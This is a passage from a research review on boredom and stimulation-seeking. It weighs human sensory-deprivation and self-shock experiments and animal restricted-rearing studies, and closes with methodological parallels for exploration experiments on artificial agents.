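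### Fifteen minutes with a shock button

Some recent experiments have offered people an unpleasant stimulus instead of a dull one. *Just think: The challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson et al., 2014) asked people to sit alone for 6 to 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, 146 students in a bare room rated their enjoyment at 5.1 on a nine-point scale. When another 44 students tried it at home, 32% admitted to cheating by getting up, listening to music or looking at their phones. In a direct comparison, also at home, 15 people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9, while 15 who had only their thoughts rated it at 3.2.

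In the tenth study by Wilson and colleagues, students first tried several stimuli, including an electric shock, and 42 of them said they would pay to avoid another shock. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that being alone with their thoughts was so unpleasant that it drove many people to shock themselves.

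Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Most of the 42 never pressed the button. The average rating of the shock was 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so it was hardly painful. People who shocked themselves had enjoyed thinking about as much as those who didn't. When asked why they did it, 14 of the 18 mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and four mentioned boredom. The original study had no group with a shock button and something else to do, so it can't show how many presses came from lack of stimulation.

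Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, repeated the experiment four times with 254 people. They adjusted the shock for each person to a level rated slightly painful and then increased it by 30%. They also added more buttons:

| Experiment | Shocks on offer | Minutes | Shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, all participants | Familiar | 15 | 45% of 55 |
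| Eder and colleagues, study 1 | Familiar, weaker, stronger or random | 15 | 89% of 70 |
| Study 2 | The same, after trying each one | 15 | 80% of 59 |
| Study 3 | None, weaker, familiar or stronger | 15 | 88% of 34 |
| Study 4 | Familiar | 6 | 59% of 91 |

The finding that some people left alone with their thoughts will shock themselves also replicates with a more painful shock. Eder and colleagues argue that people were not mainly trying to escape from thinking, because they should then have chosen the mildest distraction, but many also pressed the button for the strongest shock. In the fourth study, prompts to think about pleasant or unpleasant things changed people's moods but did not significantly change how many shocked themselves.

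The third study is less decisive. One of its buttons did nothing and so offered little distraction, yet Eder and colleagues expected people who wanted a distraction to prefer it. The median number of presses was 6.5 for that button, 13.5 for the weaker shock, 7.5 for the familiar one and 5.5 for the stronger one. People who wanted to feel something with as little pain as possible might behave this way.

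The evidence for curiosity is also weaker than it looks. Eder and colleagues expected fewer people to shock themselves in the second study, because everyone had already tried each kind of shock. The share fell from 89% to 80%, which they report as statistically significant, but their calculation appears to treat the first study's 89% as exact. If we allow for chance in both groups, a fall this large would occur by luck about 8% of the time. The median number of shocks per person rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain if trying the shocks had satisfied people's curiosity. Eder told PsyPost (*People shock themselves to avoid thinking*, 2022) that the design was not optimised for a fair test of curiosity.

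In the two studies that recorded timing, people pressed most in the first few minutes and then slowed down, whereas Jones's volunteers responded faster the longer they had been deprived. The need that Jones measured may take longer than fifteen minutes to build up. If so, these experiments mostly show how people respond to an unusual button.

### Repeating a film clip

Experiments that vary monotony provide better evidence about boredom. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, 30 people attended two hour-long sessions. They watched a documentary in one and a single clip from it on repeat in the other. They could eat M&Ms throughout, and they ate more during the repeated clip. A second experiment, also with 30 people, replaced the M&Ms with a shock button, and they shocked themselves more readily during the repeated clip. The button was available in both sessions, so a general interest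 in buttons can't explain the difference.

Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016) asked whether any bad mood would have the same effect. They had 69 people watch a monotonous, sad or neutral film while able to give themselves electric shocks. The monotonous film led to more and stronger shocks than the other two, while the sad film had no effect. People with a history of self-injury gave themselves more shocks in the first 15 minutes of boredom. The researchers acknowledged that their sample was small and not clinical, according to the British Psychological Society.

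A later experiment used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks and offered a pleasant alternative. Boredom still led people to choose the unpleasant sounds more often, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals a disturbing side effect of boredom*. This counts against the idea that bored people accept pain only because nothing nicer is available.

People deprived of stimulation seem to meet Meagher and Mason's criterion for boredom, a raised interest in stimuli of every kind. Monotony made people eat more sweets and take more shocks, and a longer stay in the McGill experiment made them ask for more sermons. No experiment gave one group all three kinds of stimulus, but apathy or anhedonia should have reduced people's interest in the sweets.

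### A panic button without deprivation

Volunteers in a deprivation experiment usually know that something unusual might happen to them. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) tested whether this knowledge could produce symptoms without any deprivation. Twenty men each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room where they could see, hear and move normally.

Ten of the men first went through a routine that suggested danger. A researcher in a white coat took their medical history and had them sign a release form. A tray of emergency drugs and equipment stood in view, and the men learned that they could press a red alarm button if they couldn't stand it any longer. The researchers told the other ten that they were a control group and gave them no button. All the men took tests of perception and thinking used in deprivation research before and after the four hours, and the researchers interviewed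 them afterwards. The men who had gone through the alarming routine did significantly worse on several tests and reported more of the symptoms typical of deprivation.

*Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) describes the result as showing that contextual cues alone can produce deprivation effects. But Zubek points out that neither the researchers nor the volunteers at McGill had expected hallucinations, and that expectation can't easily explain most of the physiological and behavioural measurements. Later volunteers, however, had often heard about the hallucinations. Researchers have also been slow to account for contextual cues. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study in which participants had a panic button and reported hallucinations and paranoid thoughts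 after 15 minutes.

Orne and Scheibe measured symptoms and test scores, not how hard people would work for stimulation. A volunteer who finds a button in a dark room may well assume the researcher wants it pressed, which could raise the overall rate of pressing in any of these studies. That assumption would not easily explain why Jones's volunteers preferred less predictable lights or responded faster after longer deprivation.

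This criticism applies more to the shock studies. In the first three experiments by Eder and colleagues, participants sat in front of a keyboard with four large buttons, and at least 80% shocked themselves. With one button, the figures were 45% and 59%. The studies also differed in length and shock strength, so the number of buttons may not explain the gap. The instructions said that pressing was optional, but two of the 36 participants in the third study had not properly understood this.

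### Confinement and quitting

Even without any suggestion of danger, a volunteer in a deprivation experiment is confined and usually alone. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, a US Army report, Myers, Murphy and Smith describe volunteers who spent four days in a dark, quiet cubicle. They conclude that the effects depend on many conditions "other than isolation per se".

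Zubek and two colleagues tried to separate these conditions in a week-long 1969 experiment. One group lived normally. A second group was confined to a small room but had books, a radio, a television, pictures on the walls and visitors at set hours. A third lived in the same room without visitors, and had background music and a slide viewer instead of the radio and television. The researchers compared all three groups with people who had spent a week in perceptual deprivation.

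Confinement alone produced about half the slowing of the alpha rhythm seen in perceptual deprivation, and isolation added nothing. Confinement also produced restlessness, poor concentration, vivid memories and experiences resembling hallucinations, although these were more common when people also had less to see and hear. But the poorer scores on mental tests came almost entirely from sensory restriction. Restlessness in a dark cubicle is therefore weak evidence of a need for stimulation, because people confined with a television were restless too. The room measured 45 square feet (about four square metres), and Zubek suggests that a larger one might have had less effect.

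Drop-out is another problem because it could make the later, milder findings understate how the average volunteer would have reacted. About a third of volunteers in the longer studies quit early, whether the planned stay was two days or fourteen. Suppose 30 people begin and ten quit, all of them badly distressed. If three of the remaining 20 are also badly distressed, a researcher who tests only those who finish will report a rate of 15%, although the rate among all 30 was 43%.

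The people who volunteered may also have been unusual, and their reactions may not generalise across cultures. In one Japanese study all 23 men completed 18 hours of perceptual deprivation, and few people quit in later Japanese studies lasting a day or two. Zubek wonders whether fear of losing face kept people in. Personality questionnaires did not predict who would quit. A combination of three was right 71% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The Rorschach inkblot test did better in two Manitoba studies. Nearly everyone who finished had scored high on an index of impulse control, while most of those who quit had scored low. Behaviour early in the stay was also a good predictor. Volunteers were more likely to quit if, after four hours, they overestimated how much time had passed, or if they were very restless on the second day.

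Volunteers who give up their pay and walk out are among those who react most actively to deprivation, so a study that drops them from its results loses evidence about motivation.

### Which findings held up

The most dramatic reports from the 1950s have held up least well. Time described hallucinations of squirrels, little yellow men and a small rocket ship whose pellets one student could feel. According to a student newspaper's account of a talk by a Dr. Scott (archived by NZETC, an online collection of New Zealand texts), most volunteers behaved as if mildly schizophrenic, with symptoms that lasted several days.

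How often people hallucinate turned out to depend largely on the definition. In one study that Zubek cites, 71 people spent three days in sensory deprivation:

| What counted as a hallucination | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Seeing any lights, spots, patterns or objects | 74% |
| The same, and unable to control them | 23% |
| The same, and believing at least at first that they were real | 2% |

After coming out of isolation, the McGill volunteers also reported that walls seemed to bulge and people seemed to change size. Laboratories in several countries later failed to reproduce this. One early attempt involved only four people, but many larger ones followed, and Zubek's group found no such distortions even after 14 days of perceptual deprivation. Zubek suspects that some peculiar combination of procedure, personality and motivation produced the original reports, and doubts that anyone will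 identify it.

Deprivation even improved some abilities. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld and a colleague found that people's memory for meaningful material was best after 24 hours of darkness and silence and had declined again by 36 hours. Several laboratories found that touch became more sensitive. In 1991, Barabasz and colleagues wrote that researchers widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial.

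The finding that deprived people seek out dull recordings, however, held up in better tests than the original. Three studies at a US Navy research institute offered recruits stock-market reports and included a comparison group, which the original test lacked. Recruits in sensory deprivation listened longer at each successive test, on the first, third and sixth days, while the comparison group listened less each time. Getting used to the procedure can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same chance to do so. Together with Jones's results, this is good evidence that healthy adults want more stimulation the longer they go without it, at least for several days.

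There is less evidence for passivity, but there is some. Suedfeld and colleagues asked people to make up as detailed a story as they could about a picture, once before a day in darkness and silence and again near the end of it. The second story was at least a third shorter, while people who had not been deprived told stories of about the same length both times. Suedfeld repeated the result, and a Japanese researcher found something similar. Suedfeld attributed the shorter stories to too much arousal, which would disrupt open-ended tasks more than simple ones. People may also put less effort into a story when they are waiting for the day to end.

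After 14 days of perceptual deprivation, Zubek's volunteers had trouble settling down to study or do much else. The difficulty lasted from less than a day to eight days, averaging three and a half, and tended to last longer in those whose alpha rhythm had slowed most (the rank correlation was 0.67). Hebb's volunteers had described the same difficulty after shorter stays. People who had sought stimulation while deprived of it therefore had trouble making themselves work afterward. Confinement alone accounts for about half the slowing of the alpha rhythm, so two weeks in an ordinary locked room might have caused some of the same difficulty.

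## How animals reared in bare or isolated conditions explore

Experimenters have kept animals in bare cages or without company for months, often from soon after weaning. Researchers call this *restricted rearing*. Human volunteers in isolation studies, by contrast, could leave when they liked, and even the long studies lasted only about two weeks. After restricted rearing, experimenters put the animal somewhere new or give it an unfamiliar object, and record what it does. Some of these animals investigate more than normally reared ones, some investigate less, and many spend long periods repeating one movement.

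### Restless dogs and rats

In 1954, the psychologists Thompson and Heron reported one of the best-known cases of heightened activity, in dogs kept in a restricted environment and partly isolated from the age of four weeks until they were seven to ten months old. The dogs were Scottish terriers, according to Scientific American's *Early Environment* (1956). Fox and Stelzner's *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog* (1966) reports that they were hyperactive and highly exploratory in new situations but did worse than other dogs on a simple maze. Normally reared dogs approached new things that looked harmless and avoided those that looked menacing, while the restricted dogs reacted diffusely to both.

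That last result makes it hard to call these dogs curious. A dog may go up to a menacing object because it wants stimulation, or because it has never learned what a threat looks like. In another experiment from the 1950s, restricted dogs failed to avoid things that hurt them, which supports the second explanation.

Fox and Stelzner ran a much shorter experiment of their own, and their records separate movement from exploration. At four weeks old, six pups went into single cages in a quiet, darkened room for a week, where they could still hear and smell other dogs. Eight control pups also lived in single cages that week, with about the same amount of human contact, but in the ordinary animal house. Eight more had received an hour of handling and stimulation every day since birth. Each pup then spent 15 minutes in an arena. A cloth from the mother's bedding and a bright toy were there for the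 first and last five minutes. These totals, added up from the average times for each period, show how the pups spent the session:

| Pups | With the cloth or toy | Exploring the arena | Aimless activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 199 s | 567 s | 135 s |
| Handled | 188 s | 495 s | 218 s |
| Isolated | 147 s | 470 s | 284 s |

Aimless activity meant sitting or pacing without reacting to the objects, the walls, the floor or any noise. The isolated pups did twice as much of it as the control pups. They moved about more, and Fox and Stelzner call them hyperactive, but they spent less time exploring the arena than either other group. The groups were small, and Fox and Stelzner give no significance tests for these times.

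The isolated pups also had trouble getting round a wire barrier to reach a person. Four of the six never managed it, and the two that did then wandered off toward the toy or the cloth.

Rats reared alone are typically hyperactive in new places too. Researchers often measure this by the distance a rat covers, which doesn't show whether the rat is inspecting its surroundings or just running. The dog and rat studies are therefore good evidence that these animals are restless, but weaker evidence that they are more eager for information.

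### Mink that investigate everything

Meagher and Mason's mink experiment gives a clearer case because they recorded what each animal attended to. They compared 16 mink in bare wire cages with 13 in enriched ones. The enriched mink had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects to handle, and they got something new every month. All the mink had lived this way for about seven months, starting at roughly three months old.

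Over eight days, the researchers presented ten stimuli, each for five minutes. Four were meant to be unpleasant: a puff of air, a handling glove, the silhouette of an eagle and the smell of bobcat urine. Four had no obvious meaning for a mink: a plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent and a scented candle. Two were meant to be rewarding: a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males only, female faeces.

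Bare-cage mink touched all three kinds of stimulus sooner. They also spent longer facing and touching the stimuli, though when Meagher and Mason analysed each kind separately, the difference was clear only for the meaningless ones. In separate tests the mink ate more treats, but this difference was weaker and did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were running many tests.

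Their scheme predicts this pattern for boredom and the opposite for apathy. Fear and hunger can't easily explain it, since the two groups showed equal signs of fear and ate the same share of their normal food.

A replication supports part of the result. In *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017) tested 20 males with 11 stimuli, again in the animals' own cages. The males included nine pairs of brothers, with one brother in each type of housing. Bare-cage mink again spent longer in contact with the stimuli overall, but this time they were no quicker to touch them and ate no more treats. Most of the males had just finished a ten-day mating season, and Meagher and colleagues suspect that this excitement had reduced boredom in both groups.

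Longer contact is therefore the most dependable sign, but an imperfect measure of exploration. In the original study, mink averaged more than two minutes touching the plastic bottle. A mink can probably learn most of what it can about a bottle in less time than that, so some of the extra contact may have been a pastime. If the enriched mink could go back to their water and toys, they may also have had a reason to cut their visits short.

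Other species have behaved in the same way. The review *Bored at home*, by Mieske, Hobbiesiefken and colleagues (2022), describes ferrets that spent more time touching unpleasant and ambiguous stimuli when they had no daily play session than when they had an hour of play each day. Meagher and colleagues cite two studies in which pigs from bare pens explored new objects more than pigs from enriched pens did. The pigs met these objects in their home pens and had plenty of time with them.

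### Chimpanzees, monkeys and rats that held back

Primates reared in restricted conditions mostly explored less. At the Yerkes Laboratories in the United States, Menzel, Davenport and Rogers raised infant chimpanzees with little experience of objects or company, and reported in 1963 that restriction had made them less responsive to objects. The wider project included 16 laboratory-reared chimpanzees but only three born in the wild, so comparisons between the two groups rest on very few animals. Fox and Stelzner count Menzel's work among the studies in which isolated primates were afraid of new objects. A frightened chimpanzee may avoid an object even if it is curious about it.

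Gene Sackett found that rhesus monkeys reared in isolation preferred simpler stimuli than monkeys reared in richer conditions did. The isolated monkeys may still have been interested in new things, since a monkey that has seen almost nothing may find a plain pattern new enough and a complicated one too much to take in.

Some dogs reared in isolation became fearful rather than restless. Fox and Stelzner describe work by Fuller (1964) on dogs kept in partial isolation from four to 16 weeks of age. These dogs had less intense social contact and handled objects less. Fuller's results suggested that release from isolation was the critical event. The dogs suddenly met many unfamiliar things and reacted with intense fear, which then became a fixed habit of avoidance.

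The most carefully controlled case of reduced exploration involved adult rats that had previously lived in better conditions. Franks, Champagne and Higgins (2013), in *How Enrichment Affects Exploration Trade-Offs in Rats*, started with 60 females. Until they were seven months old, the rats lived in groups of four in large cages, with a shelter and regular treats. They also learned their way around four arms of an eight-arm maze while the other four stayed shut. One arm led to a treat, one turned off the overhead light (rats like it off), one turned the light on, and one worked an empty food dispenser.

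The researchers then moved 40 of the rats to standard cages, where they lived alone with no shelter, treats or objects to gnaw. The other 20 stayed where they were. After two weeks, every rat went back into the maze. For four minutes the maze worked as before, except that the two disappointing arms now also set off a burst of noise. In the fifth and last minute, the four unknown arms opened as well.

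| During the last minute | Kept enrichment | Lost enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the unknown arms | 35.7% | 23.6% |
| Drop in time spent in the two rewarding arms | 27.4 points | 17.5 points |

The difference is about 21 seconds against 14. The rats that had lost their enrichment were as active as the others and had spent as much time in the rewarding arms during the first four minutes, but they were less willing to leave a known reward for an unknown arm. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the isolated pups, which moved more without learning more.

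Franks and colleagues also offered the 40 deprived rats slightly sweetened water, a common test for anhedonia. Rats that drank less tended to explore less (a correlation of 0.35), which fits apathy or anhedonia better than boredom. However, the rats that kept their enrichment lived in groups, so the researchers couldn't measure how much each one drank. The experiment therefore can't show that losing enrichment reduced the rats' interest in sweetened water.

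Unlike these rats, a rat that has always lived in a bare cage has not lost a richer environment, so it might behave differently. Still, an older study of rearing points in the same direction. Woods, Ruckelshaus and Bowling (1960), in *Some effects of free and restricted environmental rearing conditions upon adult behavior*, concluded that an enriched upbringing strengthens rats' drive to explore.

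### Pacing, circling and lying awake

Many animals in bare cages develop *stereotypies*, movements they repeat for no visible purpose. *Evaluation of different types of enrichment* (Hobbiesiefken, Mieske and colleagues, 2021) defines stereotypies seen in mice, including running the same route around the cage, jumping repeatedly toward the lid, circling while hanging from the top, and swaying from side to side with the front paws against a wall.

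Hobbiesiefken and colleagues filmed 11 female mice in conventional cages and 12 in enriched ones after 16 weeks. The conventional mice showed more stereotypies (repetitive movements) and were inactive more often. Hubrecht, Serpell and Poole (1992), in *Correlates of pen size and housing conditions*, found the same combination in laboratory and shelter dogs. Solitary dogs were less active than dogs in groups but spent more time on repetitive movement. An animal can therefore be passive for much of the day and restless for the rest, and an average of its activity would hide both.

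Pacing might be a symptom of boredom, in which case the mink that pace most should also be the most eager to investigate a new object. Or it might relieve boredom by giving them something to do, in which case they should be the least eager.

The first mink study found weak evidence that pacing relieves boredom. Mink that paced more spent less time on some of the stimuli, though none of these correlations met the study's stricter threshold. In the replication, bare-cage mink paced in 7.0% of observations and enriched mink in 0.9%, but how much an individual paced had no relation to its interest in the stimuli. Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021), in *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, pooled these two groups with a third, for a total of 79 mink, and again found no relation. Bare cages increase both pacing and interest in new things, so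 pacing is a sign of a poor cage, but it does not indicate how bored a particular mink is.

Lying still with open eyes did not consistently predict interest in rewarding stimuli. In the 2012 study, mink that did this more often touched the stimuli sooner and tended to show more interest on some other measures. This would have been surprising, because a motionless animal looks apathetic. In the replication, the link appeared again mostly among the enriched mink, and it disappeared when all 79 animals were included. Bare-cage mink also did not lie awake significantly more than enriched ones.

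Inactivity may also mean different things in different species. Meagher and colleagues mention horses that stand and do nothing and respond less than other horses to their surroundings.

### What the rat and mouse studies show together

Mieske and colleagues searched for every experiment that compared enriched with conventional housing in healthy rats or mice and recorded behaviour. They then picked out the behaviours that people have linked to boredom. Counting the entries in their main table gives this picture:

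| Behaviour | Publications | More with enrichment | Less with enrichment | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-seeking | 33 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Depression-like behaviour | 23 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Drug-seeking | 24 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Stereotypies | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Inactive but awake | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mieske and colleagues conclude that enrichment has no clear effect on novelty-seeking, although twice as many publications report an increase as a decrease. Their caution seems right, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if each publication were equally likely to report an increase or a decrease. Counting publications also gives small experiments the same weight as large ones.

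A bigger problem is that the tests don't separate curiosity from fear. Many of the 33 used an open field, which is an empty arena, or an elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two exposed ones. Rats and mice are afraid of exposed places, so an enriched rat that ventures out further may be more curious, less frightened or fitter. Enrichment could even reduce the rat's interest in novelty and yet raise its score by reducing fear.

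The results on depression-like behaviour are more consistent, and the ten most recent studies, all published since 2014, found that enrichment reduces it. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers put an animal in water or hang it by the tail and record how long it struggles. Enriched animals get more exercise and do better on tests of movement, so some may struggle longer because they are stronger. Only three of the 23 publications measured interest in sugar, which is a closer measure of anhedonia. Two found less depression-like behaviour with enrichment, and one found more.

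Drug-seeking fell in nearly every study. This is consistent with boredom and with the greater appetite for treats in mink kept in bare cages, but it would also result if stress made the reward system more sensitive. The table provides stronger evidence that bare housing harms rats and mice than it does for any single account of how they come to explore.

### Why the results split

No experiment has varied all the likely causes at once, so the explanations have to stand or fall by comparing studies that differ in several ways. These five show the problem:

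| Animals | Age at start | Duration | Lost company? | Place of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted terriers | 4 weeks | 6–9 months | Largely | New places | Very active, undirected |
| Fuller's dogs | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | Largely | After release | Handled objects less |
| Isolated pups | 4 weeks | 1 week | No more than controls | New arena | Active but aimless |
| Bare-cage mink | 3 months | 7 months | No | Home cage | More interest |
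| Rats that lost enrichment | 7 months | 2 weeks | Yes | Known maze, new arms | Less exploration |

Species alone can't explain why the findings differ. Results conflict among studies of dogs and among the 33 publications on rats and mice. Mieske and colleagues found that rats and mice respond similarly to enrichment. Sex may matter somewhat, since exploration rose with enrichment in the studies of females, and all of Franks and colleagues' rats were female.

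Age does not explain the differences any better. The terriers and Fuller's dogs were both restricted from four weeks of age, but they behaved differently from each other afterwards. The rats lost their enrichment as adults, yet they behaved more like the infant chimpanzees than like the young mink. In the review, the effect on exploration was unclear in every age group.

Meagher and Mason suggest that duration might matter because long boredom could turn into apathy or depression. This is plausible within one animal's life, but none of these studies followed the same animals from one state to the other. Comparisons between studies show the opposite pattern, with mink still eager after seven months and rats holding back after two weeks.

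Isolation fits the evidence better. In the mink replication, every animal lived alone in either type of cage, so the bare cage took away only space, water and objects. The rats also lost their companions, and the chimpanzees and monkeys had grown up with little or no company. Perhaps an animal with too few objects looks for more to do, while a social animal without companions withdraws.

Several studies suggest that company affects how caged animals behave. *Old, socially housed rhesus monkeys manipulate objects* (1993) reports that elderly monkeys in groups handled familiar objects extensively, and attributes the indifference of other caged monkeys more to living alone than to old age. Monkeys raised with a dog as a companion looked at colour slides more, and responded more to novelty and complexity, than monkeys raised with a lifeless substitute mother. In beagles, Hetts and colleagues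 concluded that social isolation may do as much harm as a small cage, or more. But their most isolated dogs moved about the most, so isolation doesn't simply make animals inactive. The rodent studies can't settle whether company itself matters, because 104 of those in the review changed company, space and objects all at once, and only six changed company alone.

*Fear of the test* explains the most. The mink and the pigs met new objects at home, while most of the animals that held back faced a strange place, a sudden release or something they already feared. Meagher and colleagues make this argument, adding that animals living alone in bare cages may be more anxious to begin with, and that the urge to investigate and the willingness to take risks are separate traits. Fear can also make an animal run, which might account for some of the restlessness. Fox and Stelzner's isolated pups often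 crouched when a person stood in the arena, although they paced when alone.

The rats fit this explanation less well. They knew the maze well and were as active as the rats that kept their enrichment, whereas a generally frightened rat would probably have moved less. They may still have been wary of the unknown arms in particular, since each one lay between a rewarding arm and an unpleasant one. The most likely explanation for the split is therefore that bare surroundings raise the appetite for stimulation, while isolation and fear keep some animals from acting on it. An experiment could test this by offering the same new objects at home and in a strange arena, to animals with and without company.

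### What later enrichment reversed

Polanco and colleagues tested whether the mink's heightened interest was lasting or temporary. Thirty young males lived for seven months in cages with only a shelf and a plastic ball. The researchers measured their interest in a range of stimuli, moved half of them to larger, enriched cages, and retested them all, typically after six days. The mink that had moved now spent less time touching the stimuli and paced less, so these two effects of the poor cages had shrunk within about a week.

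Enrichment did not change how quickly the mink touched the stimuli or how many treats they ate. The earlier replication had also found no difference on these two measures, so they may not reflect boredom. The mink that had moved to enriched housing lay awake more than before, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Company can also stop a stereotypy in an adult. *Social enrichment of the environment with infants* (1987) describes 29 pairings of a singly caged adult rhesus monkey with an unrelated, weaned infant. The two got on in 26 cases, and the partners showed no sign of losing interest in each other over the following 7 to 11 months. Three of the adults had stereotypies beforehand, and all three stopped performing them. Three animals are too few to estimate how often company would have this effect.

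The effects of early deprivation seem more persistent. Sackett (1986), in *Abnormal behavior in laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys*, concluded that monkeys deprived of stimulation early in life failed to perform normally as adults, even after extensive social experience. Fuller's dogs recovered, but slowly, and the data suggested that this was because their rigid avoidance took time to fade, not because they were slow to learn new responses. This matters for treatment because a dog that avoids everything gets no chance to learn that a new object is harmless.

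Modest enrichment can have little effect even when it comes early. Hubrecht (1995), in *Enrichment in puppyhood and its effects on later behavior of dogs*, gave some puppies chewable toys and others a few minutes of human attention each weekday. Neither affected whether they developed stereotypies, although the dogs given attention were slightly easier to approach 11 months later.

The researchers did not try to reverse the other effects. Franks and colleagues did not give the 40 rats their companions and shelters back and test them again, so the rats' reluctance to explore may or may not have lasted. Fox and Stelzner killed their pups soon after the tests to examine their brains and other organs, so we don't know whether one week in the dark had any effect beyond the day of the test.

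## Why rearing studies are hard to interpret, and the same problems in agent experiments

Studies of restricted rearing disagree partly because researchers test the animals in different ways, so the same animal could look curious in one laboratory and fearful in another. Experiments on artificial agents can have similar problems, but some are easier to fix because a researcher can copy an agent, rerun its training from the same starting point and control everything it observes.

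### Sudden release

When testing begins, an animal that has spent months in a small, quiet space has to solve a problem just after losing the only surroundings it knows. Fuller (1967), in *Experiential deprivation and later behavior*, argued that restricted dogs often failed because the sudden change overwhelmed them, not because they lacked the ability.

Tests of restricted beagles fit this view. At first they did badly at learning which place was correct. But when experimenters repeatedly switched the correct place, most eventually adjusted after only one or two errors. A dog with a permanent learning deficit should not have improved that much.

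Distress can also impair the performance of normally reared animals. In Fox and Stelzner's barrier test, the control pups yelped and were slow to find their way around the barrier, which the researchers attributed to emotional arousal.

The timing of a test can reverse its result. Sheldon (1969) found that animals preferred familiar stimuli when they were new to the environment, but preferred novel ones once they had got used to it. Adding more novelty tended to shift their preference back toward familiar stimuli. An experimenter who tested only the first few minutes would have concluded that these animals avoided novelty.

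Results also depend on how an animal enters the test. In one comparison, rats explored a new box more when the experimenter put them in it than when they could choose whether to enter. But forced exploration declined from day to day, while free exploration, if anything, increased.

For an artificial agent, the counterpart of sudden release is a *shift in input distribution*, in which the test produces observations unlike those in training. Suppose an agent trains in grey corridors and then has to explore brightly coloured rooms. Colour never varied during training, so training has not shaped the network's response to it. The network therefore responds to the new images more or less arbitrarily, and the agent might turn in circles or stand still, which an observer might mistake for passivity.

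The agent isn't frightened, and it may not settle down as a dog would. If its weights are frozen and it has no memory, the hundredth step in a colored room is as unfamiliar as the first. A researcher can check for the effect of this unfamiliarity by putting one new object in the old corridor, or by opening a door between the corridor and the new rooms so that the agent can go back. Letting one copy of the agent keep learning would show whether its behavior recovers.

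### Ability and motive

A rat may enter a blind alley because it does not know the way, or because it wants to see what is there even though it knows the way. Most maze experiments score both as errors. Woods, Fiske and Ruckelshaus (1961) studied rats from free and restricted environments and found that extra errors could reflect exploration, because there were fewer of them when the rats had a stronger drive to reach the goal.

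The error count alone can't distinguish a rat that has forgotten the correct turns from one that is exploring. Suppose a maze has ten forks, and a rat that takes a wrong turn comes straight back and takes the other one. One rat has forgotten the correct turn at four of the forks and guesses there, so it makes two errors per run on average. Another rat knows every turn but looks into two blind alleys per run, so its average score is the same. If both rats become hungrier, the second may stop looking into the alleys, while the first will still make about two errors.

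Raising the drive may lower scores on hard tasks. *Simple and complex learning in rats reared socially or in isolation* tested the idea that isolated rats start with a higher general level of drive because the testing situation is less familiar to them. On this theory, high drive strengthens whatever response is already dominant, which should help when one response is clearly right and hurt when several compete. If the theory is right, a poor score on a hard task may reflect too much drive, so the experimenter should try several levels instead of just the highest.

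Franks and colleagues handled the problem better by measuring exploration, activity and pursuit of reward separately. A rat's interest in treats and darkness did not predict how much it explored the unknown arms, and some of the rats keenest on rewards were also among those that explored most. The rats that explored less were therefore probably not just more attached to known rewards.

Task scores for artificial agents mix ability and motive in the same way, so Ye and colleagues measured coverage separately. An agent that fails a task may have explored well and then made a mistake at the end.

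Researchers can't easily increase a trained agent's motivation the way they can make an animal hungrier. Reward changes the agent's weights during training, but once the weights are frozen, changing the reward has no effect if the agent never observes it. One solution is to include the goal's value in every observation and vary it from the start of training. The agent can then learn to hurry when the value is high and explore when it is low, and the researcher can set the value at test time.

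### Treatments that come as a package

Effects that researchers attribute to isolation may come from something that happens to accompany it. Holson, Scallet and colleagues (1991), in *"Isolation Stress" Revisited*, found that rats raised alone in hanging metal cages showed profound fear in an open arena, while rats raised alone in plastic cages did not.

The difference came from handling during cage cleaning. Caretakers picked up the rats in plastic cages twice a week to move them to clean ones, but never touched the rats in hanging cages. When Holson and colleagues handled the hanging-cage rats twice a week as well, their fear disappeared completely, even though they still lived alone. The researchers also found no hormonal, chemical or anatomical sign of chronic stress in the isolated rats. Anyone who compared only the hanging-cage rats with rats housed in groups would have blamed the fear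 on isolation.

Franks and colleagues' treatment also removed several things at once, so the drop in exploration could have come from the loss of company, shelter, or treats and objects, or from the change itself.

Artificial environments also tend to differ in several ways at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether variety keeps agents exploring, and compares a maze of five forks with one of ten. The longer maze has more places to see, but an agent that tosses a coin at every fork reaches its exit only 1/32 as often. If agents from the longer maze turn out passive, scarcity of reward could be the cause. The problem is subtler in Xi and colleagues' experiments, where BabyAI had different tasks from the other environments and also listed the valid actions at every step.

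Researchers usually address this by varying one thing at a time. They could change variety alone by keeping ten forks in both mazes and changing only the look of the walls. To change control alone, they could use *yoking*, in which one agent acts and a partner receives the same observations and rewards whatever it does.

### When the baseline is poor too

Every rearing study compares one upbringing with another, so the result depends on what counts as normal. Fox and Stelzner's barrier test shows how much. They closed one side of the barrier at a time and recorded how often the pups got it right:

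| Pups | Right side closed | Left side closed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated for a week | 23% | 28% |
| Control | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Handled daily since birth | 93% | 96.5% |

The isolated pups look somewhat impaired compared with the control pups, but both groups look severely impaired compared with the handled pups. The handled pups are not a natural standard either, because their daily hour of stimulation included flashing lights, a cold room and a spinning machine.

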